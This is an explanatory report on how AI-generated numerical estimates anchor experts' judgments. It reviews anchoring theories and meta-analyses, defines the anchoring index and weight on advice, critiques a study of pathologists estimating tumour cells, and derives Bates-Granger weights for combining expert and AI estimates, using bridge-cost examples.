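# Anchoring of Expert Numerical Judgments on AI Estimates

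## Anchors, advice and AI estimates

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's numerical judgment to move towards a number they saw beforehand. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with numbers that had little or nothing to do with the question. An AI system's estimate differs because it is meant to answer the question. Suppose a transport official who must estimate the cost of replacing a road bridge sees an AI estimate of £60 million and writes down £50 million. The official might have written £50 million anyway. But if the official would otherwise have written £40 million, the AI's figure moved the estimate, and may have made it better or worse depending on how accurate that figure was.

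An anchor is a number that someone sees before making a judgment and that may pull the judgment towards it. The anchoring effect is the resulting shift. Neither term implies a mistake, although anchoring looks like one in the best-known experiments because the experimenters chose numbers that carried no information.

### The wheel of fortune

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) as one of three rules of thumb that people use when they estimate. They thought all three saved effort and usually worked, but led to predictable errors. To demonstrate the error from anchoring, they spun a wheel of fortune, numbered from 0 to 100, in front of their participants. They had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65, as Collins explains in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025). Participants first said whether the percentage of African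 countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10, and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce this 20-point difference.

Tversky and Kahneman also showed that people can supply their own anchors. They gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 in the group that saw the numbers in ascending order (1 × 2 × 3 and so on) and 2,250 in the group that saw them in descending order (8 × 7 × 6 and so on). The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little. An official who never looks at an AI's figure may therefore still have an anchor, such as last year's budget or a half-finished calculation.

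Many later experiments keep the two steps of the wheel study, in which participants first compare the quantity with the anchor and then estimate it themselves. The official with the AI's figure on the screen isn't asked to make that comparison, but anyone who wonders whether £60 million is too high is already making it.

### Three explanations

Psychologists still disagree about why a number from a wheel affects people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a loop. The official tests whether £60 million is plausible for this bridge and, if it is not, lowers the figure and tests again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Plausible values form a range, so people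 adjusting down from a high anchor stop near the top of the range, and people adjusting up from a low one stop near the bottom.

Knowledge should therefore help, up to a point. If the official thinks anything from £35 million to £50 million is plausible, they adjust down from £60 million and stop at £50 million. A bridge engineer whose range runs from £38 million to £43 million stops at £43 million, which is much nearer the middle of the range but still above it. If the AI's figure already lies within the expert's range, the expert finds it plausible straight away and adopts it without adjustment.

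Röseler and his co-authors also wrote the model as an equation, in which *t* is the time since adjustment began:

adjustment(*t*) = ⌊*t* / pause⌋ × strength, as long as *t* < number × pause

adjustment(*t*) = number × strength, from then on

Here strength is the size of one step, pause is the time each step takes, and number is the most steps the person makes. The brackets round down to whole steps. Suppose the official takes off £5 million every two seconds and makes at most four steps. After five seconds the estimate has fallen from £60 million to £50 million, and after eight seconds it settles at £40 million. People in a hurry should therefore stay closer to the anchor.

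In four preregistered studies with 898 people, Röseler and colleagues found no such effect. In one of them, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing anchors of half or twice the true length. Estimates after high anchors averaged about 1,567 km longer than those after low ones, but the gap was not significantly larger among people who had to finish a list of thirty rivers in two minutes. This test is weakened by the fact that the hurried group worked about twice as fast but did not report feeling more time pressure. In another study, which did not have this weakness, 368 people answered in about 4 seconds with a time limit and about 10 seconds without one, and the anchoring effect was much the same in both groups. The researchers concluded that psychologists should discard the model in its present form, though they still consider some kind of adjustment the most promising idea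 in the field.

The second explanation, selective accessibility, concerns memory. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed that the comparison question causes the effect. To decide whether the bridge will cost more or less than £60 million, the official considers whether it might cost about that much and recalls facts that would fit, such as the difficult riverbed, the price of steel, and another bridge that overran. When the official then has to name a figure, those facts come to mind more easily than facts that point to a cheap bridge. In *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, Chapman and Johnson (1999) suggested a similar explanation, in which people think more readily of features that the anchor and the target share, and less readily of features that set them apart.

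On this account, expertise may offer little protection against anchoring. An engineer who remembers forty bridges can recall more that cost £60 million than a novice can. However, an expert can also dismiss an absurd figure without searching memory, and one of the experiments in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* fits that idea. People took longer to produce their own estimate after an implausible anchor, presumably because they had rejected the anchor without retrieving anything useful about the target. If the account is right, the remedy is to search deliberately for evidence against the number, and extra effort alone would do little.

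Röseler and colleagues regard selective accessibility as already falsified by other researchers' experiments. But in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue from people's eye movements during estimation that both processes operate.

In the third explanation, scale distortion, the anchor changes the official's sense of which numbers are large but not their beliefs about the bridge. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed it in 2012, and *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) illustrates it with the weight of a giraffe. A guess of 1,000 pounds may seem reasonable until one has thought about a small number of pounds, after which it seems like a lot. Similarly, an official who thinks the bridge is moderately expensive will put a higher number on it after reading "£60 million". The source and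 subject of the number should hardly matter, so a figure for a different project should have much the same effect. An expert who thinks directly in pounds per square metre of deck should be less affected than one who starts from a general impression of size, though this is an inference from the theory, not a finding.

If the distortion is momentary, other numbers on the same scale should remove it. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people in Prague. Each participant spun an on-screen slot machine to get a random number from 1 to 1,000 and said whether an object, such as the Eiffel Tower, was larger or smaller than that many metres. They did this for thirteen objects and then estimated all thirteen sizes in the same order, so twelve other questions in metres separated each anchor from its estimate. Moving from an anchor of 1 to an anchor of 1,000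 still raised the estimate by about 234 metres, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 173 to 294. The number a participant had dealt with immediately before an estimate made little difference.

Bahník concluded that scale distortion is not necessary for anchoring, but allowed that participants might have remembered the anchors, which could then have distorted the scale again. He found his results easy to reconcile with selective accessibility. The theory remains unsettled, but the practical result is clearer. A number can still influence an estimate after a dozen unrelated questions, so turning to other business before asking for the estimate does not protect against anchoring.

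### Fifty years of experiments

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten that *Management Science* published online on 19 May 2026, collects 2,601 effect sizes from the experimental literature. Of these, 1,280 compare a group that saw a high anchor with a group that saw a low one. The average effect (Hedges' *g*) was 0.825, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. It remained large after corrections for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave null results unpublished.

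Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation of the answers within the groups, with a small correction for small samples. Suppose officials' estimates for the bridge have a standard deviation of £10 million within each group. A *g* of 0.825 then means that the estimates of those who saw the high anchor are, on average, £8.25 million higher than the estimates of those who saw the low one. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average answer in the high-anchor group is higher than roughly 80 per cent of the answers in the low-anchor group.

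Because *g* is the difference between the groups divided by the scatter in their estimates, the same £8.25 million would give a much larger *g* among specialists who closely agree with each other. The LessWrong post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* discusses a replication in which the raw difference between the groups shrank while the reported effect size grew, and lists less scatter as one possible reason. *g* also doesn't account for how far apart the anchors were. So although it is good evidence that a pull exists, it is a poor guide to how many pounds an AI's figure will add to a budget.

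The studies also differed greatly. Schley and Weingarten report an *I*² of 93.73 per cent, which means that nearly all the variation in the results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The narrow confidence interval describes the average, and a new study in a new setting could easily land far outside it. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides noted in *Anchoring in Economics* (2020) that strong early results had given way to weaker and less consistent ones in experiments on what people will pay or accept for goods.

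Anchoring effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it was incidental (people happened to see it but did not compare it with anything), or when it belonged to another dimension, such as a weight shown before a question about height. Effects were also smaller when researchers paid participants for accuracy or tried to counteract the bias. These are comparisons between studies, however, and studies with paid participants may differ from the rest in other ways.

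*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants that separated such influences. Debiasing attempts again reduced the anchoring effect, and the anchor influenced people less if they considered themselves knowledgeable about the question. Extreme anchors and mental load, such as a second task, increased the effect. Incentives made little or no difference, as in 1974. Paying experts to be accurate therefore looks like a weak remedy, and debiasing looks more promising. The finding on knowledge is encouraging but limited, because it is based on how much people thought they knew and does not compare professionals with amateurs.

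Anchors that reveal less about the answer (less diagnostic anchors) also had smaller effects in the metastudy. Together with the weaker results for random numbers, this suggests that people do not respond to every number alike, and that part of the average effect may come from participants who took the anchor as a hint. In Collins's example, a listener who is asked whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died may reasonably assume that the questioner had some reason to choose 75.

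### Why an AI estimate is not a dice roll

An arbitrary anchor, such as a dice roll or the position of a rigged wheel, carries no information about the answer, while an informative estimate carries some. An AI system's estimate is usually informative, because the system has drawn on past projects, published prices or the documents it was given. The evidence may be thin or occasionally absent, and someone who sees only the figure cannot tell. But treating every AI estimate as arbitrary means ignoring the evidence that many of them contain.

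Collins uses this point to criticise an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The experimenters showed the workers an AI model's prediction and told them the model was 85 per cent accurate, but in the main task it was right only about 60 per cent of the time. When the model was wrong, these workers did worse than unaided workers, which the experimenters attributed to anchoring bias. Collins replies that the workers had good reason to rely on a model they had been told was accurate. They also did better than unaided workers when the model was right. Anything that made them less likely to follow its wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow its correct ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

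Collins is right about the label, because using information that turns out to be bad is not in itself a bias. His further claim, that people usually move too little towards an AI's answer, is harder to apply to the bridge. He reanalysed data from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in which some participants chose to use a statistical model's forecasts and could then change ten of them. Their changes increased the error. Another group could adjust each forecast only by a limited amount, and their adjustments made no difference on balance. Collins also cites a review of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. But a pair can fall short because the person ignores good advice or follows bad advice, and the review's average does not separate the two. His case is strongest for routine statistical predictions,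 where a model often has a record of beating people, but there is no such record for a one-off bridge.

A number written down before the AI's figure appeared would settle the matter for the official. That number is the initial estimate, and the one given after seeing the AI's figure is the final estimate. If the initial estimate was £40 million and the final one £50 million, the official has closed half of the £20 million gap to the AI's £60 million, a weight on advice of 0.5. Whether half was too much depends on the justified weight, which is the share of the gap the official ought to close given how accurate the official and the AI each are and how far they make the same errors. The justified weight is zero for an arbitrary anchor, so when lawyers propose longer sentences after a high roll of the dice, the whole increase is error. It is usually above zero for an informative estimate, so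 an official who stays at £40 million on principle may be making as large a mistake as one who copies the AI's figure.

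## Measuring how far a number moved an expert

Calculating the transport official's weight on advice of 0.5 required knowing that the official would have said £40 million before seeing the AI's £60 million. The wheel of fortune experiment has no such starting estimate, because each participant gave only one answer. Researchers therefore use the anchoring index to compare the estimates of groups who saw different numbers, and weight on advice to compare the same person's estimates before and after seeing a number.

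### The anchoring index

anchoring index = (typical answer after high anchor − typical answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, this is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. Each extra point on the wheel added about a third of a point to the median estimate. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the groups' answers were as far apart as the anchors. The units cancel, so experiments on different quantities can be compared. In Bahník's slot machine experiment, raising the anchor by 999 metres raised the estimates by about 234 metres, an index of 0.23.

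The index alone doesn't show how much each anchor moved the estimates. Tversky and Kahneman didn't report what people estimated without seeing a number. If those estimates had been 30, the low anchor would have moved people a quarter of the way from 30 to 10, and the high anchor 43 per cent of the way from 30 to 65.

In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman asked a separate calibration group to estimate each quantity without an anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. For the bridge, a researcher would collect estimates from 100 engineers and use roughly the 15th lowest and the 15th highest as anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman could also convert each anchored answer into a percentile of the calibration group, which let them pool questions about different quantities. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes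 a similar convention, with anchors one standard deviation above and below the calibration group's mean.

These conventions matter because the distance between the anchors is the denominator of the index. If a researcher showed anchors of £1 million and £1 billion and the two groups' estimates of the bridge's cost differed by £30 million, the index would be 0.03, although £30 million is a very large error on a bridge of this size. A low index can therefore mean either that people resisted the anchors or that the anchors were absurd.

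The choice of scale also matters when plausible answers span several orders of magnitude, as casualty estimates often do. Suppose one group sees an anchor of 1,000 deaths and answers 5,000, and another sees 100,000 and answers 20,000. The ordinary index is 15,000 / 99,000, or 0.15. But the second group's answer is four times the first group's, and its anchor is 100 times the first group's. Taking logarithms compares these ratios, and the index becomes ln 4 / ln 100, or 0.30. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses this logarithmic version, with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5, although its subjects are language models, not people. Either version is valid, but a researcher should pick one before seeing the data.

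The index, when measured with arbitrary anchors, currently looks like a poor way to screen a panel for experts who are easily anchored. *Assimilation to External Cues*, by Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, reanalysed three published experiments with 344 participants and found that individual anchoring scores had no reliability, meaning that a person's score on some questions did not predict their score on others. Individual scores for advice taking were highly reliable. However, the experiments differed in several other ways, and the researchers planned a second study to compare anchoring and advice taking under the same conditions.

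### Weight on advice

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst expects an earthquake to have killed 4,000 people, sees an AI estimate of 1,000 and revises the figure to 2,800. The analyst's estimate has moved by 1,200, and the gap between the two original estimates was 3,000, so the weight on the AI estimate is (2,800 − 4,000) / (1,000 − 4,000), or 0.4. On a logarithmic scale, the weight for the same revision is 0.26.

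The measure is useful because it accounts for the expert's initial estimate. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer close to a model's prediction may come from someone who moved a long way or from someone who agreed with the model from the start. If a model estimates 1,000 deaths and two analysts move to 1,100, one from 4,000 and the other from 1,150, their weights are 0.97 and 0.33.

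*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 data sets covering 17,296 participants. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. The weight therefore reflects people's beliefs about the source as well as any automatic pull of the number. The formula does not separate the two or show whether a given weight is too high.

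An average weight can also hide how individual experts responded. A mean of 0.4 could come from ten experts who each moved 40 per cent of the way to the AI's estimate, or from four who copied it and six who ignored it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examined more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and modelled whether people declined advice, adopted it or compromised separately from the size of any compromise. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. Anyone reporting a panel's average should therefore also report how many experts did not move and how many copied the number exactly.

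### Undefined and out-of-range values

If the analyst's initial estimate is already 1,000, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. An initial estimate close to 1,000 is also a problem because it can make the weight extreme. An analyst who starts at 1,010 and ends at 1,040 has barely changed the estimate, but the weight is 30 / −10, or −3. In an average, that one value would cancel ten ordinary weights of 0.3.

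Researchers usually drop cases where the two estimates are very close. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) treats the weight as missing when the estimates differ by less than 0.15 on its task's scale. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) includes only gaps of at least five units in its summary of individual weights. It also reports how its results change with other cut-offs, which is good practice because the choice of cut-off is a matter of judgment.

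Weights below 0 and above 1 are well defined. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) repeats an older estimate that such weights make up perhaps less than 5 per cent of cases. Many researchers clip them, replacing negative weights with 0 and weights above 1 with 1.

Clipping hides some reactions to the AI's estimate. Suppose an engineer sees a suspiciously low AI estimate for the bridge, remembers a cost that the AI probably missed, and raises their own figure. This engineer has reacted strongly to the AI, but after clipping they look the same as an engineer who never read the estimate.

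Clipping negative weights to 0 can also make an AI estimate appear to influence experts when it didn't. Suppose two experts start at 40, see an AI estimate of 60 and ignore it, but on their second try one answers 30 and the other 50. Their weights are −0.5 and 0.5, which correctly average to 0. Clipping changes the −0.5 to 0, which raises the average to 0.25. The less consistent the experts are, the larger this error.

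Regression avoids the division. Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose fitting a model that predicts final estimates from initial estimates and advice, while allowing for differences between people. The coefficient on the advice serves as the weight. Researchers can keep cases where the advice equals the initial estimate, and they don't have to clip any values.

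Large disagreements count for more in a regression, however. In the simplest version, which *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* uses, each case counts in proportion to the square of the gap, so a gap of 20 counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 5. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* discusses earlier experiments suggesting that people give less weight to distant advice. If they do, the regression will give a lower figure than a plain average of the same people's weights.

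### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied these methods to professionals working with a real AI system. They recruited 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff, most with over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast or colorectal tissue. Laboratories need this percentage because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Pathologists usually judge it by eye and often disagree.

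The participants first estimated 20 images alone. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI system that detected cells and calculated a percentage. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second time limit. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial, realistic errors on the rest.

The researchers fitted a regression to the 560 estimates made with the AI:

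final estimate = constant + 0.55 × initial estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The statistical model also allowed for some participants giving generally higher or lower estimates than others. If its weights are taken at face value, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier judgment. Ignoring the constant term, the model would predict a final estimate near 48 per cent from an expert who first said 40 and then saw an AI estimate of 60. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it.

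The average error was also lower with the AI than alone, falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the AI round always came second, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful changes using a threshold of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum that direct DNA sequencing requires. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 38 of the 560 cases, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side when the AI was also wrong. In 29 cases, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the right side in agreement with the AI. Harmful changes were slightly more common than helpful ones, even though average error fell. The risk when the AI is wrong is higher than 7 per cent, because the 560 cases include many in which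 the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong.

Time pressure did not change the number of harmful cases, which was 19 both with and without the time limit. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without, but 19 cases in each condition are too few for much confidence in the difference.

For the effect of experience, the researchers used another measure. They were concerned that clipping weight on advice could mask the size of the pull, so they chose a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1:

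normalised reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − AI| + |final − initial|)

The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores minus signs. Average reliance was 0.51. It fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-level scale of experience, which implies a difference of 0.18 between people with less than 5 years and those with more than 15, though only two participants were in the lowest group. Experts who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI a little less, while those who felt more confident with the AI relied on it more.

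### Would the estimates have moved anyway?

Rosbach and colleagues interpret these results as anchoring on the AI, but they had no group that estimated the images a second time without it. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, rarely give the same answer. A pathologist whose first estimate was unusually low will probably give a higher one next time, because the bad luck or inattention behind the first is unlikely to recur, and the second estimate will tend to be nearer the truth. If the AI's figure is also fairly near the truth, the expert will seem to have moved towards it even if they ignored it.

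An invented panel gives an idea of how large this error could be. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points. The experts' errors and the AI's errors each have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the experts make fresh errors on each occasion. All of them ignore the AI completely. Because the second estimates follow the truth, the regression treats the first estimate and the AI's figure as two equally good clues to it, and gives the AI a weight of

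(1/15²) / (1/25² + 1/15² + 1/15²) = 0.42

This is close to the 0.44 in the real experiment, although no one in the invented panel was anchored. Real experts repeat many of their errors, which makes the problem smaller. If two-thirds of the variance in their errors carried over from the first occasion to the second, the false weight would be 0.14. The actual proportion in the experiment is unknown, so its 0.44 combines real pull and ordinary inconsistency in unknown shares.

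The same doubt applies to the time limit. Unaided estimates were about 13 per cent less accurate under the limit. A less accurate first estimate predicts the second less well, so the regression gives more weight to the AI. In the invented panel with fresh errors, that loss of accuracy alone raises the AI's weight from 0.42 to 0.47, more than half of the increase that Rosbach and colleagues found. Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time limits on anchoring in their own experiments, so the evidence that time pressure strengthens anchoring is weak.

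The finding on experience has a further problem, because normalised reliance ignores direction. If an expert moves from 40 to 35 when the AI says 60, they have moved away from the AI, and their weight on advice is −0.25. Their normalised reliance is 5 / (25 + 5), or 0.17, as if they had moved slightly towards it. An expert who starts at 60, the same as the AI, and then says 55 scores 0.5. Any change between an expert's two estimates therefore counts as reliance. Experienced pathologists may have scored lower because they trusted the AI less, or because their estimates were steadier.

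An analysis in the appendix provides better evidence that the AI's estimates influenced the experts. Rosbach and colleagues split the cases by whether the AI's estimate or the expert's initial estimate was closer to the truth. When the AI was closer, its estimate had a weight of 0.74 and the initial estimate 0.26. When the AI was further away, so that following it would usually make the expert's answer worse, its estimate still had a weight of 0.30, against 0.64 for the initial estimate.

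Part of this contrast comes from how the cases were sorted, since the AI is more likely to be nearer the truth when the expert's first estimate happened to be bad. The invented panel, sorted the same way, gives false weights of 0.74 and 0.16, so the whole of the first figure could be an artefact. The 0.30 is harder to explain away, especially as the false weight drops to about 0.05 if experts repeat two-thirds of the variance in their errors. Experts and AI might still misread the same images in the same direction, which would raise the figure even if the AI had no influence. Even so, poor AI estimates probably did pull these experts, by an amount that cannot be determined from the experiment.

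The number may not have caused the whole shift either, because the screen also marked the cells that the AI had detected and showed examples to explain its reasoning. A pathologist who noticed a marked cluster of tumour cells and raised their estimate was responding to evidence in the image, and might have done the same without seeing a percentage.

### Randomising the displayed number

A researcher can remove most of these doubts by letting chance decide which number each expert sees. Suppose the AI's estimate for an image is 45 per cent. A coin toss determines whether the expert sees 35 or 55, while everything else on the screen stays the same. If *w* is the weight that experts give to the displayed number, then

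final estimate = (1 − *w*) × initial estimate + *w* × (AI estimate + offset) + other changes

where the offset is −10 or +10, and "other changes" covers practice, second thoughts and plain inconsistency. The coin has no connection with the truth, the expert's skill or the difficulty of the image. On average, then, the two groups have the same initial estimates, the same AI estimate and the same other changes. All of these disappear when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's, and only the offsets remain:

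average after +10 − average after −10 = 20*w*

If the averages are 44 and 38, *w* is 6 / 20, or 0.3. In the invented panel, where everyone ignores the AI, both groups would have the same average and *w* would be 0, no matter how inconsistent the experts were. This is the same calculation as the anchoring index, but with two versions of an AI estimate instead of two positions on a wheel.

The design does not require initial estimates or a very large panel, though initial estimates make the result more precise. With 28 experts, 20 images and a standard deviation of 15 points in the final estimates, the standard error of *w* would be about 0.06 if the estimates were independent. A third group that sees no number would show how far estimates change without one and whether the AI improves them.

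Varying the label as well as the number separates the effect of trusting the source from the effect of merely seeing the number. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* gives its language models the same high and low numbers, described as coming from either a random number generator or a reliable reference source. The difference between the two anchoring indices measures the effect of the description. Researchers could do the same with pathologists. If the index were 0.35 for numbers labelled as AI estimates and 0.10 for the same numbers labelled as random, about 0.25 would come from treating the number as evidence. The remaining 0.10 would clearly be an error, provided the experts believed the label.

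Offsetting the AI's estimates makes the experiment less realistic. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI partly to observe how experts respond to its actual mistakes, and a 10-point offset is not a mistake that any system made. A pathologist who sees 55 per cent beside markings that plainly add up to less may stop trusting the display. Large offsets are more likely to arouse suspicion, and the resulting weight may not apply to ordinary AI estimates. Altered numbers should not be used in live cases, where they could affect a patient's treatment.

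If an AI gives different figures when run several times on the same case, the researcher can show each expert one of those figures at random instead of inventing numbers. The figures must differ enough to produce a measurable effect, so this works best for the uncertain quantities people most want a second opinion on.

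## Working out how far the expert should move

A short calculation gives the justified weight for anyone who has both an estimate of their own and an AI's.

### The justified weight

Call the expert's error *e*E and the AI's error *e*A. If the final estimate gives the AI a weight of *w*, its error is

final error = (1 − *w*) × *e*E + *w* × *e*A

Assume for now that both estimates are unbiased, so that over many cases the errors of each average zero. Let *s*E and *s*A be the standard deviations of the errors, and *r* the correlation between them. The expected squared error of the final estimate is then

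V(*w*) = (1 − *w*)²*s*E² + *w*²*s*A² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r* *s*E *s*A

A larger *w* removes more of the expert's error and lets in more of the AI's. The best *w* is at the bottom of this curve, where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − *w*)*s*E² + 2*w* *s*A² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*r* *s*E *s*A = 0

Solving for *w* gives the justified weight:

*w* = (*s*E² − *r* *s*E *s*A) / (*s*E² + *s*A² − 2*r* *s*E *s*A)

The statisticians John Bates and Clive Granger published this result in 1969 as a way of combining two forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the version for any number of forecasts and lists its assumptions that the forecasts are unbiased, the weights sum to one and the penalty is the squared error. An office that minds overspending much more than underspending would need a different penalty.

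Suppose the expert's errors on bridges have a standard deviation of £20 million, the AI's have one of £10 million, and the errors are independent. The justified weight on the AI's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. The AI's standard deviation is half the expert's, but its estimate gets four times the weight because the formula squares the standard deviations.

| Weight on the AI | Error variance | Typical error (£ million) |
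|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 |

An expert who moves only 30 per cent of the way has an error variance of 205, against a minimum of 80, and would have done better to copy the AI. But small mistakes in the weight add little variance. The extra variance is the square of the mistake multiplied by the formula's denominator, which is 500 here, so a weight that is off by 0.1 adds only 5.

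When the expert and the AI are equally accurate, the justified weight is 0.5, whatever the correlation between their errors (unless they always make identical errors, in which case all weights are equally good). An arbitrary anchor, such as a dice roll, should get a weight of 0 because the formula treats it as an estimate with unlimited error. The formula applies to a single expert whose estimate won't be combined with others. For a panel, the weight should be lower because the average of several experts' estimates is usually more accurate than one expert's estimate.

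### Errors that the expert and the AI share

If the correlation between the errors in the bridge example is 0.5, the justified weight on the AI's estimate rises to (400 − 100) / (500 − 200), or 1.0. At this correlation, the expert's error amounts to the AI's error plus some unrelated noise, as if the expert had read the same price list as the AI and then misremembered it. Averaging the two estimates would therefore only add noise to the AI's.

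Above 0.5, the formula gives weights greater than 1, which means moving past the AI's figure. The arithmetic is correct, but using these weights is risky because it depends on knowing the correlation well. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that forcing weights back into the range from 0 to 1 adds a small bias but greatly reduces variance.

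When the expert's errors are correlated with the AI's, the more accurate of the two should get more weight than it would if their errors were independent. People who overlook the correlation will therefore give too little weight to a better AI and too much to a worse one. A working paper by Agarwal and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), suggests that radiologists overlook it and also underweight the AI's information.

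Correlation also affects which AI is worth consulting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. If an expert has a typical error of 10, and an AI has a typical error of 9 and errors that correlate at 0.9 with the expert's, combining their estimates gives a typical error of 9.0 at best, which is no better than the AI alone. If the AI instead has a typical error of 15 but its errors are independent of the expert's, the combined error can fall to 8.3.

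The correlation between the errors of people and language models varies widely. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) measured it on two data sets, one of forecasting questions and one of effect sizes in experiments. With a prompting strategy called direct error correction, the correlation was 0.995 on one data set and 0.175 on the other. On both, correcting the human forecasts for systematic errors cut the mean squared error by about half or more, and adding the model's forecast then made almost no difference. An office should therefore measure the correlation on its own kind of question, with the prompts it uses, and check its experts for bias as well as the AI.

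### Estimating the weight from past cases

The office needs past cases for which it has the actual result, the AI's estimate, and the estimate the expert made before seeing the AI's. The six bridges below are invented examples. Each error is the estimate minus the final cost, in £ million.

| Bridge | Expert's error | AI's error | AI's error after adding £5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | 0 | +5 |
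| B | −6 | −2 | +3 |
| C | +4 | −11 | −6 |
| D | −10 | −9 | −4 |
| E | +2 | −8 | −3 |
| F | +2 | 0 | +5 |

The expert's errors average zero, but the AI's estimates were £5 million too low on average, so the last column adds £5 million to each AI estimate. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Bates and Granger also checked for bias and corrected it first, and they allowed the correction to be a percentage instead of a fixed amount. A percentage usually suits costs better, because large projects tend to have large errors.

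The sum of the expert's squared errors is 224, and the sum of the AI's corrected squared errors is 120. Multiplying the two errors for each bridge and adding up the products gives 42, which stands in for *r* *s*E *s*A. (Dividing all three by six would give averages, but the sixes cancel.) The weight is

(224 − 42) / (224 + 120 − 2 × 42) = 0.70

On these bridges the expert's typical error was £6.1 million when working alone, and would have been £4.0 million with this weight. If the office had not corrected the AI's bias, the best weight would have been 0.44 and the typical error £4.9 million. An AI with a bias steady enough to correct can therefore look much less useful than it is. If the office suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction, it can add the square of the likely bias to *s*A² and use a lower weight.

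Six bridges are too few to make this figure reliable. Leaving out bridge D changes it to 0.51. Any error in the weight carries over into the final estimate. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* explains that this is why weights calculated from past errors so often do worse than a plain average. The problem grows as the errors become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimated weight is about five times what it would be with independent errors.

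A simpler formula, *s*E² / (*s*E² + *s*A²), omits the correlation and gives 0.65 for the six bridges. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites large comparisons in which weights that left out correlations did better than weights that included them. If the office has many past cases, it could instead regress the actual costs on both estimates, with a constant term to absorb any bias.

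With few cases, it makes sense to start from a weight of 0.5 and adjust it gradually as evidence comes in. If the office counts its starting weight as ten bridges, the six real ones move it to (10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.65) / 16, or 0.56. The choice of ten is a judgment, but the review describes several Bayesian methods that work similarly, and one of them did well with few past data.

### When there are no past cases

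A weight of 0.5 on the AI's estimate is a reasonable default even if the office has no record. If the two errors are independent, averaging the estimates beats the expert alone unless the AI's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the expert's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3 times. An AI given little information about an unusual project may well exceed either limit, and its estimate should then get less weight.

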